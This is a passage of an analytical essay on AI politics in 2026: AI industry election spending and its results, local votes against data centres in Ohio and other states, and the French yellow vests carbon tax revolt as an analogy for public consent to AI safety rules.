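The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. One candidate, Bores, was a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, who analysed federal records, puts the total lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42 per cent of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

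Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Because both candidates supported AI safety laws, the result is not evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. Leading the Future kept a prominent opponent out of Congress, which may frighten other politicians, but it did not get a friendlier candidate in his place.

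Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, says that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks probably made him better known, but so did $15 million of advertising in his favour, and the result doesn't show how much difference each made.

### Safe seats and contested ones

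Leading the Future's record in other primaries looked much better. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates the group had backed won their primaries, one lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's.

These numbers are weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise its success rate by backing people who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56 per cent).

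Spending on safe seats can influence who serves in Congress, because where one party nearly always wins, its primary in effect chooses the member. Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for three Republicans facing primaries in reliably Republican districts, where outside money could be decisive, according to Fox News. A donor may also value a grateful ally more than an extra seat for either party.

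AI groups mostly stayed out of the contests that would decide control of Congress. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told him the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI that nobody had asked for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

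### What the money bought in November

Reports of the results often combined AI and crypto money into a total of $250 million, of which about $170 million came from crypto groups and $79 million from AI groups. Crypto groups alone funded the most expensive losing effort, spending more than $64 million against Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Ohio.

The table shows only the AI groups' spending in competitive seats where the winner was known by the morning after the election. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

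| Race | AI group | Amount | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Nearly $4.1m | Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1m | Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Collins (Republican) | Lost |
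| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | You Can Push Back | $977,000, in the primary | Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Davis (Democrat) | Won |
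| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 | Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

White describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group. The Guardrails Alliance calls itself a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation. A crypto billionaire funds You Can Push Back, which campaigns mainly on AI regulation.

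About $7.6 million in the table went to candidates who lost and $2.5 million to candidates who won. More than half of the money for losing candidates went to one race in South Carolina, for which Stan gives a higher figure of $4.8 million. These sums are small compared with the $79 million total, so the table can't show whether AI money usually helps candidates win.

The results follow party more closely than views on AI. All the losers were Republicans, including one that Public First supported, and two of the three winners were Democrats. If voters had judged candidates mainly on AI, the groups' positions on regulation should have mattered more than the candidates' parties.

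### Why the Republicans lost

Some commentators think voters punished the AI industry. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped fuel Democratic victories. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat in a state that usually elects Republicans. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day.

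Surveys of voters suggest a simpler explanation. In a poll of roughly 100,000 voters, about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (Boak, 2026) reports that about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that about six in ten of those backed Democrats for the House. Because almost everybody named this factor, it does little to explain why people voted differently. It is more telling that about two-thirds of voters blamed Trump's own policies for inflation. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) likewise found that voters' priorities before the election were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

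A third view is that AI stood for other grievances. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* argues that more voters feel they are losing out and that the industries driving growth have made their lives worse. Navigator's results fit this. Among people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy, 49 per cent were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 23 per cent were more hopeful. Among people confident about either, 29 per cent were more anxious and 44 per cent were more hopeful. People short of money may resent AI because it seems to benefit someone else, but fear of losing a job to AI could also make people gloomy about the economy.

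Candidates and donors used AI as a symbol too. The nickname "Data Center Darline" tied a Republican to the industry. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. Votes cast after such campaigns may reflect views of Sanders or big companies more than views of AI.

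Prices and the president best explain the national result. Republicans lost ground in places where AI groups spent nothing, and crypto-backed candidates also lost heavily. But anger about AI could have decided a close race such as South Carolina's. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same voters about AI and their voting plans before and after the campaign, or compare Andrews's gains with those of similar Democrats who did not mention data centres. After these losses, politicians may also come to see AI money as a liability, whether or not it caused anyone to lose a seat.

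### State AI laws after the election

By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the states' AI laws, and no court had accepted the administration's legal theories. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their first draft, in June, would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill as introduced is narrower than Trump's order. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

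On 19 November Trahan proposed leaving more power to the states through "floor preemption", under which state laws survive if they protect people more than the federal law does. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. The laws would be harder to compare if a state required faster reports but on fewer kinds of incident, and Congress would have to say who decides which law is stricter.

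A federal floor for AI regulation would match public opinion in the polls more closely than anything the White House has proposed, because it would guarantee minimum national standards and let states adopt stricter ones. But Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress.

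## Local votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US congressional elections, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres. Data centres are buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models, among other things. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of the 41. Pollsters had asked Americans about AI in general, but these measures concerned whether data centres should be built near voters' homes, and most of the results were legally binding.

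### What the ballots asked

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers. The 27 included five full bans and 12 partial ones. Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, also lists three temporary halts, or moratoria, in Maine. Of the 41 measures, the only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres. Rejecting the review did not amount to supporting a data centre.

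The table gives an example of each main kind of measure. The details come from Williams, Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026), and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

| Kind of measure | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Alhambra, California (82% in favour) | The city allows no data centres |
| Size limit | Sunbury, Ohio | Bans centres that use 25 megawatts or more |
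| Moratorium | Three communities in Maine | Halts development for six months |
| Public vote on each project | Grove City, Ohio | Large developments need voters' approval, for example if they cover more than 50 acres |
| Conditions | Perry, Ohio (87% in favour) | Developers who want tax breaks must give the village financial guarantees |
| Rezoning | Wilmington, Ohio (about 80% against) | Four rural plots lose the industrial zoning that a $6 billion project needed |
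| Advisory question | Joliet, Illinois | Tells officials that voters don't want new centres |

An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so a centre using 25 megawatts consumes about as much electricity as 20,000 homes. Meta's planned centre in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people, would have a capacity of up to 1,400 megawatts, or 56 times the 25-megawatt limit. A ban on large centres therefore keeps out nearly anything a leading AI company would want to build, which may be why counts of the full bans differ. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three.

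The bans, size limits and zoning votes bind local officials, but the advisory questions, most of them in Illinois, do not. Joliet's officials could still approve a data centre, though they would have to explain the decision to voters at the next election.

The score of 40 to 1 also overstates the number of separate disputes, because one dispute, in Wilmington, accounts for four of the 40. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. But Mahoney puts the combined vote against data centres at 77 per cent, not far above the 70 per cent or so of Americans who opposed one in their area in a national Gallup poll. So opponents would probably have won in many towns that held no vote.

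### From proposal to ballot in Trenton

In the summer of 2026, officials in Trenton, a city in southwest Ohio, were bringing in large data centres with the promise of jobs and economic development. One plan was for the city to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project of 18 buildings. Some residents were unconvinced and complained about a lack of transparency, Nissley (2026) reported that August in *Backdoor deal or business as usual*.

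Opponents asked for a ban, which went on the November ballot as Issue 17 and passed by 80 per cent to 20. Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, reports that the vote blocks the annexation and puts in doubt another centre that the property company Prologis had already begun to build. But the ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus under construction nearby, according to Rogelberg.

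Trenton's residents had formal representation, since they could vote for their city council. But they complained that they could not follow what officials were doing on their behalf until the plans were well advanced, which is a problem with what Schmidt calls throughput.

In other places, officials have signed nondisclosure agreements about data centre projects. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) describes how these agreements hid negotiations between a technology company and several local and state officials over a project in Boyce, Louisiana. News of the project surprised residents, and by July the site was under construction. Hawkins reports that companies use the same tactic in data centre deals around the country.

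Companies have an ordinary reason for secrecy, because a landowner who learns that a very rich firm wants his field will raise the price. That could justify hiding the buyer's name for a few months, but not hiding how much water and power a project needs until after officials have agreed to it, since residents would use those facts to object. Lazar's objection to secret authority applies to deals that hide them.

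Voters in Piqua used their formal representation to punish officials as well as to block development. They recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's $1 billion project (Herrera, 2026, *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem*). On the same day, they voted to prohibit data centres (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*).

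### How large the burdens are

Opponents most often complain about electricity bills, water, noise, tax breaks and the small number of permanent jobs. The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

Mahoney writes that the growth of data centres has contributed to soaring utility prices across the country. Whether a particular centre raises its neighbours' bills depends on who pays for the power lines and generators it needs. Suppose 100,000 households share grid costs of $100 million a year, or $1,000 each, and a new data centre adds $60 million a year. If the centre pays only $40 million, the households cover the remaining $120 million, or $1,200 each. If it pays $80 million, they pay $800 each. So a company's claim that large customers may lower bills and a resident's complaint that hers went up can both be true. In most places regulators, not town councils, set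 these terms. In Georgia, where voters elect those regulators, Democrats took control of the commission in November after a dispute over data centres and bills.

Water use varies even more, because it depends on the cooling technology and the climate. Grove City's new rule applies to projects that use 500,000 gallons a day, roughly what 6,000 Americans use at home. A centre that recirculates its cooling water may need far less. People need to know how much water a proposed centre would use in order to judge it, but they may have trouble finding out. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the business and human rights group IHRB, reports that technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep individual centres' energy and water data from communities, researchers and journalists.

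Noise from cooling systems and generators is the most local of the complaints. A hum that is inaudible a mile away may keep the nearest households awake, so a national average would be of little use to residents. Perry's voters asked for noise limits.

The tax breaks are large and easier to document. At least 38 states offer them, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026). The most common kind exempts servers and other equipment from sales tax, and fourteen states also exempt the electricity that qualifying centres use. The research group Good Jobs First estimates that Texas's exemption will cost close to $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Ruddock also quotes a Texas organiser, Matthew Rodriguez, who says rural people noticed that the politicians closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions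 to data centres.

Such an estimate measures the state's loss only if the companies would have built in Texas anyway. If a centre would otherwise have gone to Oklahoma, Texas would not have collected the revenue in the first place. But when 38 states make the same offer, the offers largely cancel out, and companies keep the money wherever they build. Legislators in at least 28 states seem to have noticed this, and introduced bills in 2026 to change the incentives.

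Building a data centre employs many people for a few years, but running it takes few, so officials who promise jobs and residents who expect few may both be right, depending on the period they mean. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an $8 billion data centre on the site of a General Motors plant that made vehicles until 2008, according to Ballotpedia. Residents are likely to compare the data centre's permanent workforce with the car plant's. Janesville's voters must now approve any development on the site that costs more than $450 million, though they did not forbid the project.

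### Memphis and the older fights

About half of the November measures were in small Ohio towns, but Mahoney, writing for Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, traces much of the opposition to Memphis, Tennessee. Groups led by Black residents, including Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green, challenged the facility that Elon Musk's company xAI built there. They objected to its pollution and to the lack of public oversight.

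Mahoney places the dispute in a longer history of environmental racism, in which some communities benefit from industry while others live with its pollution. He says data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. Jamil Davis, who organises in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told him that companies are choosing marginalised and mostly Black places. When Davis knocked on doors before the election, utility bills and data centres came up almost every time.

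The November results cannot confirm this account of where companies build, because which places voted depended on local law and on who managed to organise. They do show that some communities have more power to refuse data centres than others. Tennessee was not among the ten states, so Memphis, which Mahoney treats as the root of the movement, had no measure. In Joliet, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution, voters got only an advisory question. Sunbury residents, by contrast, could write a ban into their city's charter. Two cities are too few to establish a pattern, but experience of pollution evidently does not guarantee a binding vote.

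According to Mahoney, Black environmental activists have for generations demanded both protection from pollution and a meaningful say in whether polluting facilities come to their communities at all. Cleaner equipment would meet only the demand for protection. Similarly, Amsterdam's welfare recipients were not satisfied when the city improved a model they had asked it to stop.

### Why people turned to local ballots

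A resident of Ohio has no vote on how fast OpenAI or Anthropic develops its next model, and the Minnesota truck driver who felt powerless over AI did have few options. Zoning is one of the few powers over the industry that ordinary people already hold. They can use it without waiting for Congress, and they can see whether it worked.

Some campaigners turned to ballot measures after states failed to act. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, links the spread of these measures to Maine governor Janet Mills's veto of a statewide moratorium on data centres. In Ohio, campaigners sought a statewide ban on centres above 25 megawatts, but they needed 413,487 valid signatures by July. They now hope for a vote in 2027. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue*, reports that record turnout in November has made this harder. Ohio sets the number of signatures as a share of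 the votes cast for governor, so the voters who turned out against data centres also increased the number the next campaign will need.

Towns differ in how easily their residents can force a vote. In Wilmington, opponents filed 1,529 signatures, more than the 1,122 they needed. In Independence, Missouri, residents wanted a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, but the city said its charter did not allow one and a judge agreed. The town clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners thought the city's rules on data centres were too weak, and the council repealed the rules instead of putting them to a vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass them again at its next meeting.

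Residents who lose on a technicality like Marana's get neither the result they wanted nor a hearing on the merits. Tyler's work suggests that they will resent the lack of a hearing as well as the result.

People can vote against a data centre for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can object to a generator behind her garden, and a size limit applies equally to a centre that stores hospital records. Other voters may have wanted to send the AI companies a message and had no other ballot on which to do so. The results combine both groups, so they don't show how large each one is.

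### What a local ban can reach

These votes decide how people may use a piece of land, but they do not affect what data a company trains on, how it tests a model for dangerous abilities or whom it sells the model to. If Alhambra's ban sends a data centre to another city, the same model will run there under the same rules.

Even for the residents who voted, a ban does much less to limit electricity bills than to keep noise and heavy water use out of town. Towns share a regional grid, so a centre in the next county can raise costs for everyone connected to it. Trenton's voters face this risk from the nearby Amazon campus.

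Companies have many other places to build. Baron Fung, an analyst at the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, told Herrera that firms may move projects when they meet resistance, while progress continues overall. Oracle's executives had already told investors that they have backup options and sites in several countries. Developers may also leave before a vote. In Monterey Park, California, an investment firm withdrew its proposal in March, and residents then passed a ban that had no formal opponents, according to Governing.

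Local opposition can still set back a project by delaying it. Herrera cites Data Center Watch, a research project that counted at least 45 data centre projects, worth roughly $68 billion, that local opposition disrupted in the second quarter of 2026. The count includes postponed projects as well as cancelled ones, so much of that money may still be spent on building data centres, on the same sites or others.

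There is no count of where the displaced projects go. A company looking for a new site has reason to prefer a place where residents are poorly organised, need the tax revenue or cannot call a referendum. If companies choose this way, a town that protects itself passes the burden to people with less power to refuse it, the pattern Black organisers have complained about for years. State rules would make this displacement harder and would affect the industry more than local votes do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of the country's planned capacity.

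### Neighbours and everyone else

Local votes have a strong claim to democratic legitimacy. They give the decision to the people who will hear the generators, with one vote each, and the results are public. The campaigns were also open, unlike the negotiations in Boyce. Christiano's argument for an equal say supports these votes, especially when the alternative is a council that privately agrees to expose residents to noise in return for tax revenue.

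Industry groups respond that these votes hurt both the voters and other people. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the vote in Monterey Park signals that the area is closed for business. In the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), staff member Lindsey Short says Ohio should not "slam the door" on investment, though she adds that opponents' frustration has causes.

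A stronger version of this objection is that data centres serve people all over the world, including patients who may benefit from medicines that researchers find with AI, and none of these people had a vote in Sunbury. On Goodin's principle that everyone affected should have a say, a town that decides alone is as much at fault as the German central bank in Scharpf's example. If every town reasons this way, nobody will build data centres, even where the total benefit far exceeds the total harm.

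How much weight outsiders' interests deserve depends on how many other sites are available. When one town refuses a data centre, it can go to the next best site, and people elsewhere may face a slightly higher price or a few months' delay. That is a small loss compared with a neighbour's lost sleep. The loss to outsiders grows as refusals spread, and it could become substantial if states with nearly half of the planned capacity impose restrictions. At that point a state or national government has a better claim to decide than any town does, because it represents more of the people affected, though it should still hear from the neighbours.

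The outsiders affected by a data centre also include people who would oppose it. Residents just beyond a city's boundary may live closer to the site than most of the city's voters. Wilmington's voters could overturn their council's rezoning, but they would have had no say if the centre had been built a mile outside the city.

Companies are owed fair procedure too. In Ashville, Ohio, residents voted to block a data centre campus that was already under construction. A developer who followed the rules and spent money relying on them has a grievance that a developer with only a proposal does not have. Holding the vote before construction would have been fairer to both sides, which is another reason for officials to disclose plans early.

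### Paying the neighbours

If a data centre does more good than harm overall, its owner can afford to compensate the people it harms. Suppose 10,000 residents would each need $500 to be no worse off, a total of $5 million, while ten million people elsewhere would each gain $1. If a government overrides the residents, they lose $5 million so that others can gain $10 million, and if the residents block the data centre, nobody gets the $10 million. But if the company collects part of the gain from its customers and pays the residents $700 each, everyone is better off. The example assumes that money can make up for the harm, which is plausible for a higher electricity bill and less so for asthma. It also assumes that the payments go to the households nearest the data centre and not into a town's general budget.

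Community benefit agreements are contracts of this kind, in which a developer makes enforceable promises, for example on pollution, infrastructure or local hiring. IHRB recommends them because residents often report that companies consulted them but did not listen. It also warns that the results depend heavily on a community's capacity and bargaining power. A poor town that badly needs revenue will get worse terms than a rich one that can wait.

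A ballot can give residents some of the power they lack. Perry's voters set conditions for any developer who wants a tax break, and Grove City's kept the right to approve or reject large projects one by one. A company that wants to build in either place has to offer something. A full ban gives up that leverage in return for certainty. Amy Wong, who campaigned for Monterey Park's ban, values it because future councils cannot overturn it, even if developers fund friendlier candidates' campaigns. A ban may be the more sensible choice for residents who distrust their officials.

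It is too early to judge the results of these newer bargains. Perry's conditions date only from November. In Michigan, Google says it would pay for 2.7 gigawatts of solar power, batteries and demand reduction to cover the needs of a data centre it has proposed, according to Canary Media. That would address the complaint about bills if regulators hold the company to it, but it would not reduce noise or give residents the say that the Memphis groups asked for.

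## The yellow vests and the French carbon tax

Residents might accept a data centre next door if its owner paid them enough. Economists have long suggested something similar for carbon taxes, which make fossil fuels more expensive so that people burn less of them. The government would collect the tax and then share out the money. France raised its carbon tax without sharing out the money, and in 2018 protesters forced the government to stop raising it. Although the case doesn't involve AI, researchers have studied it closely, and the tax was much like a safety rule in that it imposed a burden now to prevent a larger harm later.

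### The tax and who paid it

France introduced its carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. According to Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, the tax had reached €44.60 by 2018, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. Based on their fuel price figures, the remaining increases would have added about 9 cents to a litre of petrol, or €4.60 to a 50-litre tank.

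The people who paid the tax had formal representation, since they had elected the politicians who set it and could vote them out in 2022. Many of the people the tax would have protected had no vote, because they were children, lived abroad or had not been born.

Douenne estimates that, before counting how the government used the revenue, the carbon tax increases of 2016 to 2018 took a share of income 2.6 times as large from the poorest tenth of households as from the richest tenth. Over the same period the government cut taxes on labour and capital, which mainly benefited people with high incomes. So protesters had a good case when they said the government was making ordinary drivers pay while it helped the rich.

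### From a petition to a freeze

Fuel prices peaked in October 2018, and a petition against them drew massive support. In November hundreds of thousands of people put on the fluorescent vests that French drivers keep in their cars and gathered at roundabouts and motorway tolls. They demonstrated in Paris every Saturday. Their complaints soon went beyond fuel to the cost of living and to France's elites and institutions. Before the end of the year, the government abandoned the carbon tax increases it had sped up.

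The tax survived and still stood at €44.60 in July 2026, according to Inzonex's *CO2-Preis in Frankreich 2026* (2026), though inflation has made that amount worth less than in 2018. Governments have remained nervous about fuel prices. The EU plans its own carbon price on heating and transport fuels, originally due to start in January 2027. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) attributes France's hesitation over the plan mainly to the presidential election a few months after that date. In November 2025 the European Parliament endorsed a one-year delay, and in August 2026 the French government postponed a rise in fuel taxes until 2028, according to 24matins' *Carburants* (2026).

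Yellow vests still marched again on 17 October 2026, this time alongside students, trade unionists and pensioners. Yaktu's *Le 17 octobre, entre 550 000 et 800 000 personnes ont manifesté* (2026) gives the interior ministry's count as 550,000 and the organisers' as 800,000. The marchers' demands included cheaper fuel and better public services.

### A tax that would have left most people better off

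In February and March 2019, while the protests were still going on, Douenne and Fabre asked a representative sample of 3,002 people in France whether they would approve of a higher carbon tax if the government paid the revenue back. The proposal raised the tax by €50 per tonne and split the revenue equally, giving every adult €110 a year. Only 10 per cent approved and 70 per cent disapproved.

Equal payments help most households because rich people buy more fuel than poor people, even though they spend a smaller share of their income on it. If petrol rose by 11 cents per litre, a couple who use 700 litres a year and heat their flat with electricity, which the tax doesn't cover, would pay €77 more and receive €220, a gain of €143. A couple on the same income who use 1,400 litres and heat an average-sized home with oil would pay €154 more for petrol and about €230 more for oil, so they would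 lose about €165 after receiving the same €220.

Douenne and Fabre estimated from official data on household spending that 70 per cent of households would gain, but only 14 per cent of respondents thought theirs would. On average, the proposal would have left people €24 a year better off, while respondents expected to be €89 worse off. (Both figures adjust for household size.) Only 17 per cent thought the policy would reduce pollution and fight climate change.

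The researchers then gave two-thirds of the respondents an individual estimate of whether they would gain or lose, based on their heating, home and driving. They told them that such estimates are right in five cases out of six. The table shows what respondents believed after the estimate contradicted them. The percentages come from the published version of the study, Douenne and Fabre's *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, and the numbers of people are approximate.

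| Before the estimate | What the estimate said | Now expect to gain | Expect no effect | Now expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to lose (900 people) | They would gain | 12% | 18% | 70% |
| Expected to gain (35 people) | They would lose | 16% | 3% | 81% |

Bad news seems to have been far more persuasive than good news, though 35 people are too few to say by how much. Douenne and Fabre call this motivated reasoning, meaning that people who already disliked the tax looked for reasons to keep disliking it. Their evidence is that the tax's strongest opponents were the most likely to dismiss good news, and that this pattern was stronger among highly educated people.

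Some of these people may have been less irrational than that suggests. The survey introduced the proposal with the words "The government studies" so that any distrust of the government would affect the answers. Someone who doubts that the €110 will arrive, or that it will still arrive in five years, can reasonably expect to lose money even if she accepts every figure about her heating. The estimate covered only her energy use, so it gave her no reason to trust the government to pay.

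Douenne and Fabre estimate that convincing people they would gain from the tax made them about 50 percentage points more likely to accept it. But this estimate comes from people whose minds the experiment could change, who were probably not the angriest. The survey's timing also made opposition look more settled than it was. In surveys before and after the protests, about half of the French accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax.

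### Money, distrust and distance from Paris

Lost income started the revolt, since the petition was about the price of petrol, but it doesn't explain everything. The demonstrations went on long after the government had cancelled the tax increases. By then many yellow vests wanted a share in making the law and were demanding referendums that citizens could call themselves, so cheaper fuel alone would not have satisfied them.

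Distrust best explains why repayments were so unpopular. In earlier research that Douenne and Fabre cite, people without affordable alternatives to fossil fuels saw carbon taxes as a pretext for raising money. France's use of the revenue had made that suspicion reasonable. But the survey can't separate distrust of the government from dislike of the tax, because every respondent read that the government was behind the proposal. Telling half of them that an independent body would make the payments would have helped to show how much distrust mattered.

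The French policy institute IDDRI links the protests not only to the tax but also to the withdrawal of public services, insecure work, and feelings of powerlessness and lack of respect. A carbon tax is especially hard on someone who has to drive further because the nearest hospital or post office has closed. She may also conclude that officials who take the metro to work didn't think of her. In Pitkin's terms, she has formal representation but sees no sign of descriptive or substantive representation.

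The evidence for this last explanation is less precise than Douenne and Fabre's, but the three explanations complement each other. The price of fuel led people to protest, distrust meant that an offer of money would have had little effect, and the sense of being ignored helps to explain why they kept protesting. A lack of representation therefore seems to have turned a tax dispute into a revolt against the government, though it probably would not have done so without the rise in fuel prices.

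### The Citizens' Convention on Climate

In April 2019, after a national debate meant to calm the protests, President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' assembly on climate policy. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020.

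According to Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020) in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, Macron had promised to put the convention members' most fully developed proposals to a referendum or to parliament "sans filtre" (without a filter). The members took him at his word, and the convention wrote that its success would largely depend on the government passing on the proposals without rewording or adapting them.

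Macron rejected three proposals and promised to pass on the other 146, Natura Sciences reports. Many members later felt that he had broken his promise, and they gave the government low marks. For example, they had wanted to make ecocide (severe damage to the environment) a crime, but the government chose a lesser offence. The climate law of August 2021 contained a weaker version of the members' proposals, according to a legal report for Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers.

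How much the members achieved depends on how one counts modified proposals. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations and another 51 per cent in modified form. Only the first group meets the members' own standard, but including the modified ones brings the total to 71 per cent, which the study considers a larger impact than people generally assume. It also found that some recommendations had not been part of the political debate before the assembly took them up.

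The 71 per cent figure is generous if the changes removed the point of a proposal. *Nástroje deliberativní demokracie*, a Czech thesis that followed selected proposals into French law, found that most had been changed in ways that limited their original intent. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. That preference is understandable after a revolt against a tax, but it means politicians chose which of the citizens' ideas to use.

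Unlike the Swiss assembly on AI, which was promised nothing, the members had a promise from the president, but they could not enforce it. A referendum would have let the public decide, but Courant points out in *Deliberative Versus Direct Democracy* that the members decided against one for most of their proposals. Everyone else in France, including the yellow vests who had asked for referendums, therefore had no more say over the proposals than before.

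Macron's promise of no filter may itself have done harm, because it gave members a reason to feel cheated by every change. If he had asked only for advice, a government that adopted or adapted 71 per cent of it would have looked responsive.

### Canada's rebates

Canada introduced a policy like the one Douenne and Fabre described in their survey. From 2019 the federal government charged for the carbon in fuel in provinces without a comparable scheme, and returned most of the money to households in regular payments. The charge rose each year, and the Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax". In 2025 Mark Carney, the new prime minister, ended the charge for consumers, although his own Liberal Party had introduced it. Large industrial emitters still had to pay.

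So rebates do not guarantee consent, even when people receive them, but they may still help. The Canadian charge lasted six years and the Liberals won two elections while it was in force, whereas the French increases ended within weeks of the first large protests. The countries differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to the rebates. Canadians also faced a sharp rise in prices after the pandemic, and drivers see the price of petrol every week but a rebate only a few times a year.

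### How far the comparison with AI goes

A rule against training dangerous AI models would share the carbon tax's main political weakness. If it worked, people would notice what they had to give up but not the disaster it prevented. It would also have to outlast several governments, and probably become stricter as the technology improved. A mandate from parliament would satisfy Christiano, but France's tax had one and its planned increases were still abandoned. People who already regard AI policy as an elite project may also disbelieve reassurance about a safety rule, much as many French people disbelieved good news about the tax.

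A carbon tax takes money from almost every household, while a limit on AI training would fall first on a few companies. Everyone else would mostly lose things they never had, such as a medicine that nobody discovers, and few people protest over that kind of loss. Safety rules for AI also start with more support. A large majority of Americans want them even if they slow development, whereas only about half of the French accepted a higher carbon tax in calmer times. The yellow vests are a closer comparison when AI itself raises people's bills or threatens their jobs, because people are then angry about harms they can already see.

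Compensation would also be harder to arrange, because nobody can work out what a household loses when a company delays an AI model. Douenne and Fabre could estimate a household's loss from the carbon tax using its mileage and its boiler, and most people still didn't believe the estimate.

A freeze would also do more damage to an AI rule than to a carbon tax. A tax frozen at €44.60 still discourages people from burning fuel, though less than the government had planned. A limit on AI written in 2018 and never updated would be of little use for judging the models of 2026.

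## Does public anger at AI help or harm safety?

Americans who object to AI have mostly used petitions and votes, but in April 2026 attackers struck the homes of an AI company's head and a local politician who supported a data centre.

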